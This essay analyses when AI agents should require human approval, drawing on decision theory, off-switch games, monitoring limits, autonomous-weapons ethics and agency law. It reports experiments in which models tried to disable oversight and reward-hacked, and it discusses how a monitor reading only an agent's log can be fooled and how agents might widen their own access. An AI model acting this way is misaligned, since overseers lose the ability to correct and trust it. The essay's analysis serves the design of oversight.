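- Keeping them for good is worth nothing. Of these two options, deletion is better.
- Next week, however, the legal department will finish an audit that shows whether anyone needs the files. Another week of storage costs $20. Waiting for the audit, and then deleting the files only if nobody needs them, is worth 0.99 × $1,000 − $20 = $970.

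Waiting beats immediate deletion by $480, although deletion looked like a good idea, because the company chooses after it has learned the answer. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the gain from choosing later as E[max] − max[E], where E is the average over the possible outcomes. E[max] is the average result of picking the best option in each case once the facts are known, which is $990 in the example. max[E] is the result of picking the option that looks best on average today, which is $490. The difference is $500, and subtracting $20 for storage leaves $480.

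Now suppose the company could restore the deleted files for $200. Deleting them immediately would be worth about $988, which is more than waiting, because the company can still act on the audit when it arrives. So irreversibility affects when to check as well as how much is at stake. Someone can review an easily undone action afterwards and reverse it if necessary, but a review of an irreversible action has to come first to be of any use.

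The approval rule gives the same $500 for the archive, but only if *d* includes what the approver will find out during the week. An approver who has to decide on the spot, using only the agent's own description, gets none of it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the general point that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Many approval gates hold the action for ten minutes without anyone learning anything useful in that time.

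Economists have disagreed about how widely the irreversibility effect holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, review claims that it often fails when the decision is about how much to invest, and argue that it holds more widely than those claims suggest. The dispute hardly affects approval gates, since an approver usually faces an all-or-nothing choice, for which the original result is secure. However, the OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting was real but mattered much less than correct estimates of the forest's ordinary values. Companies may similarly gain more from better estimates of *p* and *H* than from a theory of waiting.

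Sunstein raises two difficulties that apply to agents. One is that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on how people describe the act. Every act is irreversible in the sense that nobody gets the time back, and losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. A designer who looks only at the software will describe the new ambulance routing (change C) as reversible and overlook any permanent harm to patients.

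The other difficulty is that both acting and not acting can cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's example is climate policy, where emissions are hard to take back but so is the money spent on reducing them. An agent that finds an intruder copying customer records may ask for permission to disconnect the server. If the approver is asleep, the intruder will have the records by morning, and the theft can't be undone. Requiring approval for every disruptive action would then lead to the harm it was meant to prevent. In cases like this, it would be better to let the agent disconnect the server and have a person decide whether to reconnect it.

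### When an agent has reason to ask

So far the company has decided when the agent must wait. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent would have reason to wait without being told to. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The third option is an approval gate. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Call the action's value to the human *U*, which may be positive or negative, and let switching off be worth 0.

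If the robot decides alone, it can do no better than max(E[*U*], 0), by acting if the action is good on average and otherwise switching off. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead exactly when *U* is positive, which is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than the first amount, because the human picks the better option in every case. It has the same form as Fisher's value of waiting, with the human's answer as the information that arrives.

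Say *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting alone is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 8 on average, because the judge allows all the good actions and none of the bad ones.

Real people make mistakes. If the human gets it wrong with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 8 − 14*e*. That falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 6/14, or about 43%. So asking can be worthwhile even if the human is wrong quite often, at least if asking itself has no downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favorable model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake.

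The 43% figure also depends on the assumption that the human errs equally in both directions. With separate error rates, deferring is worthwhile when 6*d* > 8*f*, which is the approval rule with *c* set to zero. An approver who approves everything has *d* = *f* = 0 and changes nothing. One who blocks half the requests at random makes things worse, because the good actions they stop would have done more good in total than the bad ones would have done harm.

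Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. More generally, an agent that is certain of the human's wishes has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result, that an agent with an imperfect human will leave its off switch alone only if the agent is uncertain.

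An overconfident agent most needs checking but sees no reason to ask for approval. The designer cannot solve this by making every agent very unsure of itself, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents in practice normally have settled goals. If that is right, a company should decide when approval is required instead of leaving it to the agent, using its own estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

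Asking also has drawbacks, and the original result holds only if it has none. In the example, a perfect judge adds 6, so asking is worthwhile only if it takes away less than that. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes such drawbacks. In one version of its game, the agent should ask only when its own information suggests harm and the chance that the human will need to step in is high enough.

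### What the approver has to know

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows, as well as their own preferences. People who approve an agent's work rarely know that much. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) changed the game in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* so that each side sees only part of the situation.

In one of their examples, a human wants an agent to delete some files. The computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The agent has code that suits one version or the other, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

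| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks for permission, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth +1 on average. If the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to +1.75. The old code is fairly safe on either version, so asking about it only risks a mistaken refusal. The human also learns from any request that the code is new.

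Here it is even better for the agent to ask the human which version the computer runs than to ask for approval. If the human tells it, the agent can run the code exactly when it works, and the average is +2.

Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, the pair can do as well as possible with the agent never asking. If the reverse is true, they can do as well as possible with the agent always asking. Whoever has the extra information should either make the decision or share that information with the other.

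The proof assumes that both sides reason perfectly, which neither people nor agents do. A proofreader finds errors that the author missed, even though both read the same page. In the same way, an approver can be useful without knowing anything the agent doesn't, as long as they don't make the same mistakes. But an approver who reads the agent's summary and follows its reasoning to the same conclusion contributes very little.

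### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people should keep control of agents, whatever the figures for a particular action, because risks increase as people give up more control. They sort agents into five levels, from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to agents that create and run new code beyond limits set by their developers. They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects each of fourteen values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency.

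They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. An agent with access to more systems can do more damage, and steps that are safe separately may be dangerous together. They acknowledged that autonomy also has benefits, such as efficiency and help for disabled users, but found no clear benefit in going to the highest level. They reached this judgement by reasoning about kinds of risk, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

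The argument is strongest for agents that could remove their own limits, because once an agent has removed them, nobody can correct a mistake by changing the rules. Widening the agent's access rights (change D) is a small step in that direction. It raises the possible loss from everything the agent does afterwards, so the company has a reason to have someone review the change first.

The argument settles less for ordinary approval decisions. Removing an approver who catches some harmful actions increases the expected harm by *p* × *d* × *H*, but it also saves the work of review and allows good actions that the approver would have blocked. The claim that risk rises with autonomy doesn't establish whether the added harm outweighs these two benefits.

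Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a good argument against letting a single computer start a war. But people discovered the error because they had a second source of information. Human approval would have added little protection if they had seen only the system that showed the missiles.

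*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) gives twelve arguments for a similar position. It calls an AI system fully autonomous if the system can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. Several of the arguments concern systems that may be working against their users. The paper cites experiments in which models tried to disable oversight when strongly pushed towards a goal, and cases of reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well. These are good reasons for some check outside the agent, because a dishonest agent would not report its own misconduct.

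Other arguments on their list make human approval look less useful. They warn that people trust AI systems blindly, which would make *d* small. They also note that a model may leave parts of its reasoning out of its written explanation, and an approver often has little else to read. They mention job losses too, but employing someone as an approver doesn't show that the person prevents harm.

One argument rests on the OECD's count of AI incidents in the news, which rose from under 100 before 2023 to over 600 soon after ChatGPT appeared. The number of users and journalists' interest were also rising steeply, so the count is weak evidence about the risk per use, and it doesn't show whether an approver would have helped.

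Adewumi and colleagues consider the objection that AI companies already have extensive safety measures, and reply that these measures do not guarantee safety. Human oversight does not guarantee it either, so the two should be compared by their actual error rates. Adewumi and colleagues also let developers decide which form of human oversight suits each use, so even someone who accepts all twelve arguments could choose live monitoring or regular audits over approval of individual actions.

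### Does the check have to be human?

The approval rule does not refer to a person. A machine check also has a *d*, an *f* and a *c*, and if they match the human's, the company can switch to it without preventing any less harm. So if the purpose of approval is to prevent harm, such a machine check can clearly replace the human one.

A machine may be the better choice even if it catches less harm than a human. In the example of the database with rollback, a harmful change costs $200,000. A human who blocks half the harmful changes, at $50 per review and with 2% mistaken refusals, saves the company about $40 per change after costs. A machine that blocks 40% of them, at ten cents per check and with 1% mistaken refusals, saves about $75.

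The company could also use both, but then the human adds value only by catching what the automatic check misses. If the human blocks half of the harmful changes that the check missed, they prevent about $60 of expected loss per change, which roughly pays for the review. If the human and the check tend to catch the same mistakes, the review costs more than it saves. A company that measured its approvers before it installed an automatic check would have to measure them again.

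People may still know things that no machine check can access. A finance manager who heard on the phone this morning that a customer is disputing an invoice would know that the agent shouldn't delete it. Nobody wrote this down, because nobody expected an agent to need it. The manager can therefore catch mistakes that even a better model would make with the same files. A contractor hired to work through the queue of requests, who didn't take the call, would probably approve the deletion. The manager's advantage lasts only until the agent can access the same information.

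## Risk to life as the test

A company can put a price on a billing database and weigh it against the cost of a review. Many people think it is wrong to decide this way when somebody might die, and that a human should always be involved. They could mean that no machine may decide to kill a person, which is the main issue in the debate about autonomous weapons. They could also mean that a human must approve any action that might lead to a death, even if nobody intends harm. A hospital that lets an agent update its pharmacy software has to consider the second claim, and arguments about the first may not help it much.

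### Machines that decide to kill

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human involvement once a person has switched it on. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that armies and states have a duty not to let a machine use lethal force unless a human has judged that killing to be legal and morally justified. The laws of war tell attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. People have to interpret these rules, unlike the rules of chess. For example, to decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, a soldier has to work out what that person is doing and why. Asaro thinks the law requires this kind of human deliberation, so a machine that correctly distinguished civilians from combatants would still not satisfy it.

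On this view, human review would still be required even if machines measurably outperformed people. If a machine is better at recognising civilians, the army should use it to advise soldiers. That is a good answer as long as a soldier advised by the machine does at least as well as the machine alone. If soldiers sometimes overrule correct advice, some civilians will die who would otherwise have lived, and Asaro has to explain why human judgement is worth those deaths.

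In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, held that a person has to make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines cannot do this, since they have no morality and do not die. Critics have compared using machines to kill people to exterminating vermin, and Heyns thought this reaction deserved attention. He accepted that robots might sometimes follow the law better than people. For example, a frightened soldier may shoot a stranger immediately, while a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. But if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide who dies, it remains wrong however well they perform.

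Heyns also argued that people can do more than the law requires by showing mercy to an enemy they could lawfully kill. This is partly an argument about results, because mercy saves lives. To test it, someone would have to compare the number of people soldiers spare out of compassion with the number they kill out of fear or anger.

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could follow. The second is that a machine cannot act for moral reasons, and this objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Such a machine resembles a sociopath who kills only legitimate targets but does not care whether they are legitimate. Many people would object to an army that deliberately recruited such sociopaths,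 or soldiers who follow all the laws of war but fight out of racial hatred.

Purves and colleagues regard this as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but it could be outweighed if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers, so it doesn't support an absolute ban. They also accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to choose its victims faces an objection that an ordinary landmine does not. The selective landmine might still be better overall, because it could spare civilians.

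A related argument is that people owe it to each other to entrust moral decisions, including harmful ones, only to agents that can recognise what is morally at stake and want to get it right. This helps explain why nobody would want a psychopath as a criminal judge, even one whose verdicts were usually correct. But people also have an interest in not being killed, and it would be perverse to prefer more wrongful deaths just because a human could answer for them afterwards.

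Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues that if a machine did understand the value of life, it would be so much like a person that creating it to kill and be killed would be cruel.

Several philosophers doubt that being killed by a machine is morally special. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because other weapons also offend against dignity and the term has several meanings. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly. A robot that protected soldiers by endangering civilians could fail that test, but some robots could pass it.

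Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other humans, who can understand what a life is worth. The objection to autonomous weapons would then depend on what soldiers have implicitly agreed to, and it is hard to know whether their agreement is that specific.

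These arguments are strongest when a machine picks out a person to kill. An agent that changes ambulance routing (change C) does not pick anyone out, and if a patient dies, the death is an accident. Someone could accept everything Asaro and Heyns say about weapons and still let the agent change the routing without approval.

### Where weapons policy stands

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots':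 Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

In a working paper for the experts' August meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting all others to targeting objects that are military by nature. A system that shoots down missiles could be legal under such rules even if no human approved each shot.

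US policy does not require a human to approve every strike. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what level is appropriate. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the new version describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical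 decisions. Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September.

### The school in Minab

Early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. American forces were using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

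Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Suppose that a human did approve it. What that approval could have achieved depends on which of the reported causes is true:

- If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer who saw only that intelligence might well have approved the strike too. The officer would have needed a recent photograph, or someone who knew the area.
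- If somebody ignored a warning, a human had the chance to prevent the deaths and did not take it. Approval could have worked, and there is someone to question about why it didn't.
- If officers simply trusted the AI's recommendation, they approved the strike without making the judgement that approval is supposed to add.

Asaro anticipated the last case, warning that a person who must confirm a stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. The figure of 1,000 targets a day doesn't show how long anyone spent on this one, since many officers could have worked at once and some targets may have been on file for years. But if approval is meant to show respect for the people who may die, the approver needs time to think about them.

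### Is death more than a large loss?

A company that uses the cost–benefit rule can include deaths by putting a price on them. Suppose it counts a death as a loss of $10 million. If nothing else is at stake, a $50 review by a perfect approver is worthwhile when the risk of death is above 1 in 200,000. Below that, the company skips the review and accepts the risk of death to save $50.

One reason to treat death as a threshold instead is that nobody can compensate the person who dies. When an agent deletes billing records, the company can pay its customers for the trouble, and they may end up no worse off. After a fatal dispatch error, any payment goes to the patient's family and may replace lost income.

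Another reason is that the victim did not accept the risk. Patients who agree to surgery accept a chance of dying because they hope to get better, but someone who calls an ambulance has not agreed to let the dispatch centre skip a review, and probably gets none of the $50 it saves. The cost–benefit rule treats the centre's saving and the caller's loss as if they belonged to the same person.

Both reasons have limits. Money can't fully make up for severe brain damage either, so a threshold based on compensation would have to include some injuries. And people impose small risks of death on strangers whenever they drive to the shops. This seems acceptable partly because most people benefit from being able to drive and the risks are spread widely. Similarly, callers might accept unreviewed updates if faster updates made the ambulance service better. They would have more reason to object if skipping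 review only saved the operator money.

The two reasons support a higher standard of checking than the company would choose if it counted only its own losses, but neither requires the check to be human. A person having a heart attack would presumably prefer whichever check caught more mistakes.

### Almost everything carries some risk

If every action that might lead to a death needed approval, the rule would cover almost everything an agent does in a hospital or a telephone network. A new font in the patient records could make a 1 look like a 7. A slower login page could delay a nurse in an emergency. With that many requests, reviewers would develop approval fatigue and let dangerous changes through too.

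The hospital could instead require approval only above a certain risk, say one in a million. But an agent that makes 20,000 changes a year, each just below the limit, would add about a 2% chance each year that somebody dies, without anyone having approved any of the changes. A developer in a hurry could also divide one risky change into ten parts that each fall below the limit. A cap on the total risk would avoid both problems. However, someone would then have to decide which changes justify using up part of the allowed risk, which means weighing risks to life against other benefits after all.

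There is also no good way to measure a one-in-a-million risk for a particular software change. It is easier to ask whether anyone can describe how the change could kill somebody, including what would fail, who would be left without help, and whether staff would notice in time. This is easy to describe for the ambulance routing, because the software could send a crew the wrong way and the patient's heart could stop before anyone corrects the mistake. Nobody is likely to think of a plausible way for a new font on the canteen menu to kill someone, but the same font on a drug chart should be checked more carefully.

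Risk to life is probably the best version of the threshold. If a change could plausibly kill someone, that is a reason to review it carefully, and people don't need to agree on a price for a life or an exact probability first. The test will miss failures that nobody thought of, and people will disagree about what is plausible.

### When waiting kills

Even a change that could plausibly kill someone should not always wait for human approval. Suppose a fault in a telephone network sometimes drops emergency calls, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death each hour it continues. An agent has written a fix, which itself has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a death. An approver can review it in two hours.

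If the agent installs the fix now, the risk is 1 in 100,000. Waiting for a perfect approver would remove that risk, but the fault would continue for two more hours, adding a risk of 20 in 100,000. A perfect review would have to take less than six minutes to be worthwhile, and one that catches only half of dangerous fixes would have to take less than three.

Valuing life more highly doesn't change this answer, because people could die from a bad fix or from the wait for approval. The company runs the faulty network, so it can hardly treat deaths from dropped calls as somebody else's doing. This weakens the argument for approval that causing a death with a bad fix is worse than letting one happen while waiting. The callers face both risks, and they have good reason to want the fix now.

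The answer depends on the estimates, which may come from the agent. If the fix really carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, a perfect two-hour review removes five times the risk that the delay adds, so the fix should wait. The company therefore needs its own estimates of both risks and should have an approver who can respond in minutes.

### Two routine changes

Two recent failures show how a change that endangers lives can look routine beforehand. No AI agent is known to have caused either.

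On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) examined internet-connected services at 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of the hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, such as systems for viewing health records or monitoring a fetus. The study did not measure whether patients came to harm. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected hospitals ran its software.

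According to CrowdStrike's own review, the company had stress-tested the feature behind the update in March, and several similar updates had worked well in April. An automatic checker then passed the July file because of a bug. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it did not do so with this file because it treated the file as new data for an existing program. A human who relied on the checker's result and the record of earlier updates would probably have approved the file too.

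In September 2025, the Australian telephone company Optus upgraded a firewall, and for about 14 hours many people in several states could not reach the emergency number, 000. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage independently for Optus, counted 455 failed calls, and at least two deaths were linked to the outage. Optus and its contractor, Nokia, had already completed fifteen upgrades in the same programme without such a failure. Schott found that this time staff used the wrong instructions, which left out the step of first diverting calls away from the equipment. They had also rated the job as having no impact on network traffic.

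A rule requiring special approval for risks to life might not have stopped either change, because people had already classified both as routine. At Optus, the rating itself was wrong, and an approver who saw "no impact" on the form would have had little reason to examine it closely. It would have been more useful to ask what would happen to a 000 call if the firewall stopped passing traffic, and a few test calls after the upgrade could have revealed the failure within minutes.

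## Approval because the decision belongs to someone

An approver at Optus could have helped only because something was wrong with the upgrade. But some arguments for approval apply even to an agent that never makes a mistake. One is about authority. If an agent sells its principal's car for an excellent price without asking, the principal can admit that it was a good sale and still object that the agent had no right to make it. Another is about respect. If a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant can admit that the software assessed them accurately and still object that nobody at the bank considered their case.

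### What an agent may do for its principal

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An agent has *actual authority* to do something if it reasonably believes at the time, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. An owner who says "sell the car for at least $5,000" gives the agent express authority to sell it and, presumably, implied authority to advertise it. The law doesn't generally treat software as an agent in this sense, but the test is still a good guide to when an AI agent should ask.

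Accurately predicting what an owner would decide does not give anyone the authority to decide for them. A neighbour may know a car's owner well enough to be certain that the owner would accept $5,000 for it, but still can't sell the car, because the owner never asked them to. Authority can also end before anyone withdraws it. If an agent asked to sell the car learns that the owner's daughter has just started a job she can reach only by car, it should no longer assume that the owner wants to sell.

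In change D, an agent correcting a sales report finds that it needs write access to another system. Somebody chose to give it read-only access, and that choice, as well as the task itself, is evidence of what the principal wants, even if the agent could argue that getting access is part of the task, like advertising the car. If the agent could widen its access whenever a task seemed to need it, the restriction would have no effect. The new lending rule (change E) raises a similar problem. A bank that tells an agent to reduce defaults probably wants it to look for patterns in old loans, but that doesn't mean the agent, or an engineer who approves its code, may decide who gets a loan.

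The law lets a principal *ratify* an unauthorised act, or approve it afterwards, as long as the principal knows the important facts. It is better for the agent to ask first when the principal would be stuck with the result, either because nobody can undo it or because an outsider who reasonably relied on the agent can hold the principal to the deal.

### How consent thins along a chain of agents

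Authority is harder to trace when agents hand work to other agents. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) describes how a person's consent loses its meaning as robots delegate tasks to one another. In one example, a resident tells a home robot to keep the house tidy. That robot asks a kitchen robot to clean the kitchen, and the kitchen robot gets a delivery robot to dispose of expired items. Each step may be a reasonable interpretation of the one before, but most people who ask for a tidy house haven't agreed to let a robot throw their things away. The later robots also know less about what the resident said and why, and the resident may have changed their mind by the time the last one acts.

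Haklidir proposes a score between 0 and 1 to decide when a robot must ask for consent again. The score rises with the irreversibility of the action, the age of the consent, the number of robots in the chain and the vagueness of the original permission. If a patient agreed to "daily care assistance" three hours ago and the third robot in a chain is about to give them medicine, the score is 0.495. That is above an illustrative threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead. Irreversible actions need fresh consent whatever the score, and by default no robot may pass its permission on.

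Nobody has calibrated the weights or the threshold yet. A score also makes a lack of authority look like a matter of degree. If the patient has just said "don't touch my pillow", moving it gets a low score even though the patient has refused, because the move is easy to undo and the instruction is recent and clear. Haklidir's scheme includes a separate list of things the person has ruled out, and for questions of authority that list matters more than the score.

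Software agents can lose the meaning of an instruction in the same way. A manager asks one agent to clean up old accounts. That agent asks a second to remove inactive users, and a third deletes everyone who hasn't logged in for 90 days, including staff on parental leave. An approver at the last step sees a request to delete inactive users, which looks fine. To catch the problem, the approver would need to see the manager's original request or ask the manager about it.

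### Checking the goal from outside

A principal who has authorised a goal may want to confirm that the agent is still pursuing it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that the agent's own record of what it has seen and done may not be enough to settle this, however carefully anyone reads it.

In one of their examples, a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that another system translates into an actual destination. If the alias leads to service B instead, and B responds exactly as A would have, the agent updates the wrong service but its record is the same. A monitor that reads only the record has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record would not help. Somebody has to bring in outside information, such as proof of where the alias leads. Li and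 colleagues call the point where such information enters an *anchor*.

The argument applies only if both cases could actually occur, which designers have to establish for each system. When it applies, a human approver who sees only the agent's log can do no better than the monitor.

A company can't always determine before an agent starts whether it will keep its goal. Li and colleagues prove that no program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether that system will keep its goal forever. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. The result covers all systems and unlimited time, so a company may still be able to verify a particular agent for a limited task. But it is a reason to keep checking the agent while it works.

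### How many steps between checks

Li and colleagues also give a formula for how far apart the checks can be. Divide the work into steps, such as one round of editing and testing code. Let *p* be a lower limit on the chance that a step is correct, given that all the steps before it were. The chance that *L* steps in a row are all correct is then at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. If the company wants this figure to be at least τ, the largest number of steps it can allow between checks is

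*L*\* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋

where ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the answer is 13, because 0.95^13 is about 0.513 and 0.95^14 is about 0.488. The answer changes a lot with both numbers:

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.95 | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| *p* = 0.99 | 68 steps | 10 steps |

The formula assumes that each stretch of work starts from a correct state and that *p* holds in every situation the agent might meet. The steps don't have to be independent. A mistake that the agent fixes within a step doesn't lower *p*, but the formula doesn't account for repairs made in later steps. The definition of a correct step also has to cover any irreversible consequences, and Li and colleagues want a check before every serious irreversible action, regardless of how the other checks are spaced. A company has to measure *p* for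 its own agent and tasks.

A target of 0.5 allows almost half of the stretches to contain an error when they reach the checker, so a lot depends on the checker. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps with eight checks, each of which corrects at least 99% of the faulty work that reaches it and never spoils good work. The chance that an error gets past at least one check is then no more than 3.8%. If each check is only guaranteed to correct half of the faulty work, the upper limit rises to 89%.

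The formula doesn't require the checker to be human, and Li and colleagues accept automating routine checks. In their example, once someone has confirmed where the alias leads, software can run the tests. But if a release would change what the service is meant to do, the principal has to authorise the new goal. They conclude that human judgment is "an ineliminable structural requirement" for AI systems that serve human purposes.

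Li and colleagues prove that some information has to come from outside the agent's record, but a sensor or a trusted register could supply it. The need for human judgment comes from their starting assumption that the goal is whatever the principal has laid down, and that the principal is a person or an institution. The assumption is reasonable, because an agent that replaced its goal with a better one would no longer be acting for its principal. But it is a claim about authority that the mathematics doesn't prove, so the theorems won't persuade anyone who rejects it.

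### Authority in advance

A principal can give authority in general terms, long before an action. A shop owner who tells the manager to restock whenever supplies run low doesn't have to approve every box of paper. Similarly, a company can set rules that let an agent restart servers or issue refunds under $50, and the agent then has the company's authority each time it does so. A machine can check whether a particular action falls within the rules. So if approval is meant to protect the principal's authority, a person has to grant that authority and decide when to change it, but doesn't have to approve every use of it.

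A principal could even tell the agent to do whatever it thinks the principal would approve. Under the legal test, this would give the agent very wide authority, including for some actions the principal would turn out to hate. But the principal would have little idea what they had agreed to, so their consent would be weak even before the agent delegated anything. General authority works better when the principal can foresee the kinds of action it covers. The agent should still ask before taking a kind of action nobody had considered, or before changing its own goal or permissions.

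### Bearing the weight of a decision

Even if a decision clearly belongs to a court or a bank, the people it affects may have a claim on how the court or bank makes it. Susienka argues that grave decisions need a human, relying on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called *recognition respect*, the respect people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. A judge shows a defendant this respect by bearing the moral weight of the sentence, which means endorsing it as right for this defendant while being aware of what it will do to their life. A judge who merely reports an AI's conclusion has not endorsed the sentence in this way.

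Susienka thinks the people who hand over these decisions lose something too. Judges who have to apply a harsh law to the person in front of them have a reason to keep asking whether the law is right, and they may stop asking if a machine applies it instead. As citizens hand over more decisions, they may also feel less responsible for how their society treats people.

Susienka's argument is weaker where it objects that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, and that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. Doctors rely on the same kind of statistics when they recommend a treatment. Good doctors also consider what is unusual about the patient, but an AI system often can too. This weakness doesn't affect the point about moral weight, which doesn't depend on what evidence the decision-maker uses.

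Susienka allows exceptions. For example, someone from a group that the courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and Susienka wouldn't necessarily object. This makes sense if society owes the defendant a human decision, since people can usually waive what others owe them.

### Doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, at least for government decisions such as bail and welfare, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of such a right. People choose the data for a machine's decisions and design the software, so almost every such decision already involves humans. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a human gets involved after the machine has classified someone, and Huq asks why the timing should matter.

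One possible reason is that a human can correct the machine's mistakes. Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a fair assessment has to count all cases, including those where human reviewers overturn correct decisions. People with weak claims will appeal too, and people with more money or education may be more likely to appeal. Starting in 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

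None of this answers Susienka, who thinks something is missing even when the AI is right. But Huq also argues that a human decision can be an indignity. An official who ranks people quickly may dislike or look down on them, whereas a machine is impersonal, and some people would rather not have a powerful stranger examine their failings. The wish for a human to decide may be little more than taste, and the next generation may not share it.

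This seems right about many welfare claims, but less so about a life sentence, where most people would probably want the judge to have thought about them. Huq also opposes using machines for ethical or morally charged judgments, which include many of the decisions that worry Susienka. For other decisions, Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of accuracy, fairness and privacy. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

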